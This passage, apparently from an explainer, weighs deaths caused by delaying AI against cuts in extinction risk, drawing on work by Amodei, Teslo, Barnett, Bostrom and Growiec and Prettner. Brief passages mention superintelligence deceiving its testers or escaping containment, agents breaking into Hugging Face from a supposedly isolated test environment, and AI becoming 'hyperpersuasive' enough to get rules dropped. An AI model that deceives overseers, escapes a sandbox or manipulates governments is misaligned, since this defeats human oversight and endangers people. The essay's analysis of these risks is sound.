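| Showing that the drug works | Pick patients who are likely to respond | Waiting for the disease to progress |
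| Showing that it is safe | Predict some toxic effects from the molecule | Finding rare or delayed side effects |
| Manufacturing | Improve production and quality checks | Building and inspecting factories |
| Health systems | Identify people who need the treatment | Training staff and paying for care |
| Funding | Reduce spending on drugs that fail | Attracting money for diseases of poor people |
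| Trust | Answer patients' questions | Winning over people who distrust the companies |

Treatments are sometimes delayed because nobody has had the right idea. In the 1990s, researchers testing the drug xanomeline for Alzheimer's disease noticed that it reduced hallucinations, but they shelved it because it caused vomiting and stomach pain. Others later combined it with trospium, an existing bladder drug that blocks its effects outside the brain, and the FDA approved the combination for schizophrenia in 2024. Dattani and Trefethen use this case to show that a drug can succeed before anyone fully understands the disease. The case also suggests that AI could have helped patients years earlier by proposing the combination sooner, even if the trials had taken just as long.

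In other cases researchers have the idea but cannot deliver it widely. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for his particular mutation. Teslo writes that the scientists have all the scientific knowledge they need but cannot easily repeat the treatment for the next child. Manufacturing costs too much, partly because of regulation.

Even an approved cure can take many years to reach most patients. The hepatitis C drugs that came too late for Amodei's father went on sale in the mid-2010s. The World Health Organization estimated that only about a fifth of people with the disease worldwide had received them by the end of 2022. A better AI model might help find undiagnosed patients, but governments would still have to pay for tests and treatment.

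### The Covid-19 vaccines

Design can take up very little of the time needed to develop a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and about two days later Moderna and the NIH had settled the sequence of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it in March, a trial in 30,000 people began in July, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use in December. An AI model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days out of those eleven months. Design was this quick because researchers had already spent years on messenger RNA and on stabilising the spike proteins of coronaviruses.

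The trials were also far quicker than usual, for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped phases they would normally run one after another, and the virus was spreading so widely that infections accumulated quickly. The effect of Moderna's vaccine was also unmistakable. Of the first 196 people in its trial to fall ill with Covid-19, 185 had received the placebo.

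Both sides of the argument about AI can cite this case. Most of the wait came after the design stage, and a better model could not have shortened that part much. But the case shows that trials need not take eight years, at least when a treatment works extremely well and governments are desperate for it.

### Why Amodei expects a century of progress in a decade

The fullest optimistic answer comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published in October 2024. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he accepts that five things would limit what it could do:

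- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals take time to grow, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the need to avoid harm slow things down, and clinical trials belong here.
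- **The laws of physics.** These are absolute.

He considers the first three the main obstacles in biology, and thinks people become an important one once trials begin. But he expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time. For example, AI might develop a test in cells that replaces a long animal experiment, or help improve the trial system.

His prediction depends on his view that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Examples include CRISPR, genome sequencing and messenger RNA vaccines. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, which he takes as a sign of skill. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but he says it took another 25 years for anyone to realise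 it could edit genes.

Amodei argues that most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue many at once. He guesses that they would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that they could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The 5 to 10 years would begin only once AI this powerful exists, which he thought could happen as early as 2026.

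The CRISPR example is persuasive but selective. In hindsight, we can easily see that someone could have had a successful idea sooner, but nobody keeps a list of the equally clever ideas that failed. The later steps also took a long time. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen pieces of DNA, but regulators did not approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023.

Amodei says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. Trials do need many more patients when the benefit is small. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18%, a trial needs about 6,000 patients per group, but about 200 per group are enough if the drug cuts deaths to 10%. Amodei thinks trials of very effective drugs could take about a year in all, and that regulators could arguably have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in two months.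 But approving them that fast would have meant accepting much less evidence, because volunteers needed two doses several weeks apart and the FDA wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the second.

### Shorter trials

A trial that needs fewer patients does not always finish sooner. Teslo argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. If a drug prevents deaths that would otherwise occur after five years, researchers may need only a few hundred patients, but they still have to wait five years.

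Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests in rats without ovaries predict women's responses to a drug so well that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. Yet only two drugs for the disease are in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Companies already have a good way of choosing candidates, which is what AI is supposed to give them, but most still don't develop osteoporosis drugs.

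One remedy is a surrogate measure, such as bone density, that changes before patients feel any benefit. Surrogates can save time and attract research money. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but only about half the time for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research spending. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would raise research investment by 7% to 23%.

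AI could find new surrogates by searching old trials for patterns. Someone then has to show that they are reliable, and the effort to qualify bone density took 12 years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an unnecessarily long approval process, but there is also good reason for caution. In a trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised the density of women's spines by about a third without significantly reducing spinal fractures, and the women who took it broke other bones more often.

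AI can already help find patients for trials, a step that KFF's *Bench to Bedside at AI Speed* (2026) describes as a critical bottleneck. The cardiologist A.J. Blood and his colleagues built RECTIFIER, a tool that uses a general language model to check medical records against a trial's entry rules. In a randomised comparison published in 2025, which covered about 4,500 heart patients, 35 people enrolled after screening with the tool and 19 after manual screening. Both numbers are small, but enrolling almost twice as many patients with the same effort could save a slow trial months. The trial would still have to follow each patient for just as long.

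AI might also find the right patients for drugs that seemed to have failed. The University of Cambridge's *AI can accelerate search for more effective Alzheimer’s medicines* describes how researchers used a model to sort people in a completed trial by how fast their disease was likely to progress. The drug had not helped the whole group, but it appeared to slow decline by 46% in patients with early-stage, slowly progressing disease. Benefits found by dividing up a failed trial afterwards can be due to chance, so a new trial would have to confirm the result.

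Simulating a full trial is further off. A program can predict how a patient would have fared on a placebo, which lets researchers recruit fewer people for the comparison group. In April 2025 the FDA also announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and human cells. But to predict how a new kind of drug will affect a whole person, a model needs data from people who have taken similar drugs, and, as Teslo points out, those data come from trials. Transformer makes a similar point about cancer, where the necessary data have to accumulate "at the pace of natural aging".

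Automated laboratories would speed up an earlier stage. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed a robotic laboratory to test more than 36,000 combinations of ingredients for making proteins outside cells, and had cut the cost by 40%. AI can therefore direct physical experiments, but these reactions were quick and easy to measure, unlike the growth of a tumour in a mouse.

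Governments could save time without new technology. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the researchers notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that sites there start giving patients drugs about twice as fast as US sites. She also points to China, whose biotechnology companies now account for more than half of large Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. She attributes much of this to faster trials, though China also has many more trained scientists than it once did, and cheaper labour.

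### Institutions and the pace of change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Medicine is one of their examples. They agree that clinical trials are a bottleneck but complain that discussion often stops there. They want to know what prevents computer-based testing and how regulators could work differently.

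They are less fair to the optimists. They link to *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of a view that often ignores organisational and regulatory obstacles, but Amodei lists those obstacles and discusses trials at length. Their disagreement with him is about how quickly intelligence can remove them.

Evidence from software hints that speeding up one step may speed up the whole process much less, even with no cells to grow and usually no regulator to satisfy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Making one part of a process 2.8 times as fast would speed up the whole by 30% if that part originally took 36% of the time. The rest of the time presumably goes on deciding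 what to build, reviewing it and testing it.

The comparison is rough, since more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, and companies may need longer to reorganise. But if so much of the gain is lost before software is released, medicine would probably keep no more of it, because mistakes there can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), writing that the use of AI in such fields lags decades behind its invention. One of their examples is a sepsis warning program that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

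Drug company executives are also sceptical. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) describes the reaction to a video that accompanied Anthropic's stock market listing in November, in which Amodei reportedly predicted cures for cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness within ten years. Executives replied that AI cannot bypass trials and approval, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, told people not to expect a cure for cancer within a decade and said that scientists understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. The 5% figure can only be a guess, but Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's board, so he has little reason to belittle AI.

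Some people in the industry expect AI to overcome even political obstacles. At a dinner, an employee of an AI company told Teslo that her work on regulation was hardly worth doing because AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". If the plan for faster cures is for AI to persuade governments to drop their rules, many people would see that as a reason to slow AI down.

### How much of a delay in AI reaches patients

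The same arithmetic gives an estimate of the pass-through, the share of a delay in AI that becomes a delay in treatment. If better AI would make medical progress *K* times as fast but arrives twelve months late, researchers still make twelve months of ordinary progress in the meantime. With the better AI, that progress would have taken 12/*K* months. Treatments therefore arrive 12 − 12/*K* months late, and dividing by the twelve-month delay gives a pass-through of 1 − 1/*K*.

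| Assumption | Speed of medical progress with better AI | Delay to treatments if the AI comes 12 months late | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials are full, and extra candidates only wait | Unchanged | None | 0% |
| Medicine responds to AI as software releases did | 1.3 times | 2.8 months | 23% |
| AI saves 20% to 25% of the time, as Goldman Sachs estimates | 1.25 to 1.33 times | 2.4 to 3 months | 20% to 25% |
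| Early research becomes ten times as fast, and trials still take 8 years | 1.43 times | 3.6 months | 30% |
| The same, after governments have halved the length of trials | 1.8 times | 5.4 months | 45% |
| Amodei is right about powerful AI | 10 times | 10.8 months | 90% |

Kapoor and colleagues give no figure, but if institutions set the pace, the pass-through from AI delays to treatment delays is probably below a third. The reforms they hope for would raise it, because with faster trials AI could shorten a larger share of the wait, and patients would lose more when AI comes late. Javorsky, who thinks intelligence is not what holds treatment back, would put the pass-through close to zero for superintelligence.

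Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* that health depends more on the growth of the whole economy than on medical research. If they are right, a delay to medical AI would matter little, but a delay to general AI could postpone many treatments by almost as long as the delay itself.

Long trials do not by themselves make the pass-through low. The 30% in the table assumes that each advance has to wait for the trials of the one before, as it would if researchers needed those results to choose the next target. If they can carry on without them, a molecule chosen eleven months late starts and finishes its trials eleven months late, however long they take. Someone who expects a low pass-through therefore has to show that laboratories depend on earlier trial results, or that finished candidates are already waiting for money and patients.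 Teslo has evidence of both, though it is stronger for osteoporosis than for cancers with quick surrogate measures.

Amodei's 90% also applies only to a delay in AI far more capable than today's. If the next model made early research just 20% faster than the current one does, getting it a year late would delay treatments by about 20 days on the 12-year path. A pause could still delay treatments much longer than that if it also postponed every later model, including those Amodei has in mind.

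## Weighing deaths from delay against the risk of catastrophe

Once someone has settled on a pass-through, a single multiplication gives the number of lives a slowdown would cost:

lives lost = deaths per year × share that new treatments would prevent × delay in AI in years × pass-through

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI would lead to treatments that prevent 10% of those deaths, and a slowdown delays AI by one year, which delays the treatments by 0.3 years (a pass-through of 0.3). The slowdown would then cause 60 million × 0.1 × 1 × 0.3 = 1.8 million additional deaths.

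Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.2 million lives on average, more than four times the number of deaths the slowdown causes. The deaths prevented equal the deaths caused if the slowdown lowers the probability by about 0.022 percentage points, or 1 chance in 4,600. Other assumptions change that figure a lot.

| Assumptions | Lives lost | Cut in extinction risk that would make up for them |
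|---|---|---|
| Treatments prevent 1% of deaths, one-year delay, pass-through 0.3 | 180,000 | 0.002 points |
| Treatments prevent 10%, 126-day delay, pass-through 0.3 | 620,000 | 0.008 points |
| Treatments prevent 10%, one-year delay, pass-through 0.3 | 1.8 million | 0.022 points |
| Treatments prevent 10%, ten-year delay, pass-through 0.3 | 18 million | 0.22 points |
| Treatments prevent 50%, one-year delay, pass-through 0.9 | 27 million | 0.33 points |
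| Treatments prevent every death, ten-year delay, pass-through 1 | 600 million | 7.3 points |

The figure in the last row is more than 3,000 times the figure in the first, but opinions about the risk differ even more. Someone who thinks a few years of safety work would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10% should accept any delay in the table, but someone who puts that chance at one in a million should accept none of them, because removing the risk entirely would save only 8,200 lives on average. The medical assumptions change the answer mainly for people between these two positions. If a year's delay cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents more deaths on average than it causes when treatments would prevent 10% of deaths with a pass-through of 0.3, but not when they would prevent half with a pass-through of 0.9.

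Counting lives also gives every death the same weight. Most people who die of disease are old, and a new drug might give them ten more years, while the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Measured in years of life, 1.8 million deaths from delay are a loss of 18 million years, which a cut of only 0.0055 percentage points in the risk of extinction would offset. This adjustment no longer applies if the treatments would stop ageing, because a patient who just missed them would lose centuries of life.

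For a smaller catastrophe, a slowdown would have to reduce the risk by more to save the same number of lives. If a pandemic would kill 10 million people, a slowdown would have to lower its probability by 18 percentage points to save an expected 1.8 million lives.

### Barnett's figures

Barnett, whose case for faster AI rests largely on the benefits to people alive today, has made a calculation of this kind. In a reply to a critic, he supposed that AI had a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that a ten-year pause would halve it. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. He compared this with the one percentage point of risk that the pause would remove, and concluded that even a two-year pause would not be justified by this measure.

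The 680 million includes all deaths worldwide in those ten years, including those from car crashes and murders. Barnett assumed that AI would otherwise have prevented them all, starting on the first day. If AI would have prevented 10% of them, with a pass-through of 0.3, the pause leads to about 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of the population. That is a quarter of the number of lives the pause would save on his own estimate of the risk, so his conclusion reverses.

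The round figure of a billion deaths from a ten-year delay is too high even on Barnett's generous assumptions, because fewer than 700 million people would die in that decade. Deaths are rising as populations age, from about 63 million a year now to a projected 74 million in 2035. If they kept rising at that pace, the total for a decade would not reach a billion until around 2060.

Barnett's critic agreed that pausing AI is a mistake if future people are given no weight and each year of a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe by less than about one percentage point, but expected a larger cut. That threshold assumes that AI would prevent nearly every death, so it should be much lower for anyone who expects AI to prevent fewer.

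### Why Bostrom's first model tolerates a 97% risk

Bostrom's February 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares life expectancies instead of counting deaths. It begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom calculates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73.

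He then supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, for good. About 0.07% of such people die each year, or 1 in 1,400. If the yearly chance of death never changes, remaining life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so people could expect 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

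(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The division is correct, but the 97% limit depends on the figure of 1,400 years, so it applies only if AI ends ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. By a common estimate, curing all cancer would add about three years to life expectancy in rich countries, and for a gain of that size the limit is 7%.

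### Waiting for safer AI

Launching now or never is an artificial choice, because developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In his second model, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. Waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, but some people die before they can benefit. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

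Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *m*₀ is the present yearly chance of death (1/40), *m*₁ is the later yearly chance of death (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which risk falls. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

Under the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to a certain level and then launch. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Once the risk reaches 19%, another year of work would raise the chance of success by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, which would cancel the gain.

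| Risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when safety progress is neither slow nor fast, because slow progress makes waiting pointless and fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The risks at launch, shown in the second column, are more alarming than the waits. If safety research is nearly stuck, launching is optimal in the model even with a 69% chance of killing everyone, since most people now alive would otherwise die before the risk fell much.

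Bostrom then adds three refinements:

- **Discounting.** People may care less about years in the distant future. He uses a rate of 3% a year for his middle case.
- **Quality of life.** Life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer, for example twice as good.
- **Diminishing value.** Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom therefore lets each extra year add less than the one before, so that doubling a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable.

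His formulas give the following results when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Model | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Risk at launch in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| With life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
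| With diminishing value | About 1 year | 8.4 years | 21% |

The refinements change the waits by a few years, and the risk at launch remains high. Discounting has a much larger effect on the original choice between launching now and never launching. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 present years and one of 40 years is worth 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

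Discounting also makes the limit more sensitive to how long new treatments take to arrive. In Bostrom's main models, the death rate drops on the day of the launch, although he says elsewhere in the paper that trials and distribution would hold back gains from AI just short of superintelligence. If the new treatments arrived 20 years after a launch, the undiscounted limit would fall only from 97% to 95%, while the discounted limit would fall from 44% to 21%.

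### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work on a superintelligent one. Once developers have built it, researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

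A month of waiting therefore adds the most safety just after developers have the system and before they fully deploy it. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause at that point lasts from a few months to a few years. In some, speeding up the earlier stage is also worthwhile, because the period of rapid progress then starts sooner. This is the reasoning behind the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

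He also models safety tests in which a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. Repeated tests therefore expose a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. With tests, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if they are willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

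The argument is weakest in assuming that developers can build superintelligence and keep it contained while they study it. If it could deceive its testers or escape, the risk would begin when developers built it, and hurrying through the first stage would bring that risk sooner. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were far from superintelligent, but the break-in began in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

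Bostrom argues for a late pause and against stopping now, and he lists ways a badly run pause could backfire. Work could move to military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. A temporary ban could become permanent. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that leads are only a few months long, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends.

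### Whose preferences the model leaves out

Häggström objects that the calculation is about how long and how well people live, and hardly about what they want. He thinks that if you asked people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would dismiss the question before naming even 1%. He calls it paternalism to reply that they misunderstand their own interests. He would require informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

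Governments have not asked the world's patients to consent to a slowdown either, though people could at least reverse that decision.

Bostrom also posted the paper on an online forum, where several readers pointed out that parents want their children to outlive them and that many people want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom had anticipated part of this. He argues that a grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers, so the two preferences roughly cancel out. This works for relatives who are already alive, but not for the grandchildren someone hopes to have, because they don't yet have preferences that could offset that person's.

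Even a little concern for future generations changes the result. One reader proposed assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, that sacrifice would extend the wait from 9.4 years, the optimum in Bostrom's simplest timing model, to almost 20. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

### Who would get the extra years

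Another group of objections concerns distribution. Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A reader pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares about the future should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children.

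Bostrom answered that the first model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that he added the later models because the first leaves so much out. He also thought that deliberately killing people might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same. This is a fair defence of the 97% figure. But the later models also average over everyone, and in them launching is often the best choice at a risk of 15% or more.

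Averages also hide unequal benefits. If only 3% of people received the treatment and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy would still double to about 81 years. Under the first model, a launch with a 50% chance of killing everyone would then be justified. Some readers also feared outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to dominate everyone else forever. The model omits these, since the worst outcome it includes is everyone dying quickly.

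Bostrom does discuss fairness between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. He considers the opposing view that a life is complete at about 70 and extra years matter much less after that, which would favour waiting because the young have more of a normal life to lose. He rejects this view partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

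Those patients wanted to go on living, which is good evidence against the cup, but they were not choosing a gamble that also put their grandchildren at risk.

### Medical progress without superintelligence

Bostrom's main models hold the death rate constant until the launch. Some readers thought this biased the argument, because ordinary medicine or specialised AI might lengthen lives in the meantime. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would soon fall by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of them would still be alive. He does not estimate how likely such a fall is, but he told readers that progress on longevity had so far been slow.

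Suppose better medicine raised people's average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence to 100 years. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the simplest timing model would rise from 9.4 years to 17, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 8%. Aguirre's plan to restrict general AI while promoting specialised tools therefore has some merit even under Bostrom's assumptions, because each treatment those tools deliver makes it less urgent to risk launching superintelligence. But the tools would have to achieve far more than they have so far to add 60 years to the average life.

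Bostrom told his readers that he would not necessarily endorse the view that only existing people count. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that share the decision in a "moral parliament". He also states in the paper that it does not by itself support any policy. Häggström predicted this defence and calls it a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack. Bostrom states the limits openly in the title and the text, but his motto urging developers to be swift is easier to remember than a list of exclusions.

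### Why two economists accept only 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach almost the opposite result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for humanity whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. The economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if this goes well, and everyone dies at once if it goes badly. With a discount rate of 3% and what they consider a realistic aversion to risk, the planner builds the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

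| | Bostrom's first model | Growiec and Prettner |
|---|---|---|
| What AI brings | 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | Growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75% |
| Who counts | People alive today | Humanity for as long as it lasts |
| Value of having more | Each extra year counts in full | Extra consumption soon adds almost nothing |
| Discount rate | None | 3% a year |
| Highest acceptable risk | 97% | 0.28% |

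The acceptable risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the planner's aversion to risk. Growiec and Prettner represent this aversion with θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At their preferred value of 1.5, no amount of wealth can raise well-being above a certain ceiling. If θ is 1, there is no ceiling and the acceptable risk rises to 45%. If θ is 2, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.001%.

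The 0.28% figure also depends on how close well-being already is to its maximum. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence level, at which life is worth no more than death. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level, which puts well-being at 99.5% of its maximum. A planner with so little left to gain will accept very little risk. If subsistence were one fiftieth of present consumption, which seems at least as plausible, the same formula would allow a risk of about 9%.

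The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model gains wealth but no extra years of life, and this is the assumption that matters most for medicine. They mention that AI might design vaccines, but only as a way to lower the risk of extinction from other causes, a risk they consider tiny compared with the one from AI. The calculation leaves out ordinary deaths from cancer or heart disease. They acknowledge that lower mortality would make the gamble on AI more attractive.

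The limit is 44% if we instead assume that wealth has no value, that AI only lengthens life, and that the person choosing discounts at 3% and cares only about their own future. This is the discounted version of Bostrom's first choice. Most of the difference between 0.28% and 44% therefore comes from what AI is expected to deliver and whose point of view the calculation takes. The point of view matters because curing ageing could transform the life of each person now alive but does little to help the species survive.

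Growiec and Prettner add a reason to be more careful about risking humanity's survival than one's own. People who risk their own lives may leave children behind, but after extinction nobody is left to have children. They also worry that the people who will decide, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, seem unusually willing to take risks.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

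Growiec and Prettner's planner already gives some weight to future generations, but a discount rate of 3% keeps that weight small. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years, and extinction would prevent those births. If each of them counts as much as a person alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth about 140 million lives, compared with 8 million when only people alive today are counted. The 1.8 million deaths in the example of a one-year delay would then be worth accepting if the delay cut the probability of extinction by 1 in 77,000.

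At a 3% discount rate, the same thousand years of births count as only about 4.4 billion people, and the answer barely changes. Many philosophers think it is wrong to value people less merely because they live later, and would discount only for the chance that humanity dies out anyway.

Counting lives further into the future produces far more extreme results. Häggström recalls that in 2013 Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. At that value, a cut of about 1 in 5 billion would justify the one-year delay, and no realistic estimate of medical benefits could match the value of reducing the risk. The 2026 paper leaves out these future lives, and Bostrom has postponed an analysis that includes them.

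Someone can devote a whole career to helping strangers and still believe that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, so some of his readers were wrong to suggest that the person-affecting view is simply selfishness. One can also give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive. In the thousand-year example, if each future person counts for one hundredth of a living one, they add the equivalent of 1.3 billion people, and the one-year delay must cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.019 points instead of 0.022 to be justified.

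Giving future people more weight can strengthen the case for or against delay, because it magnifies any effect that delay has on the risk of extinction. If a long pause made nuclear war more likely, or if safe superintelligence would have prevented a deadly pandemic, the same 130 billion lives would count against the pause.
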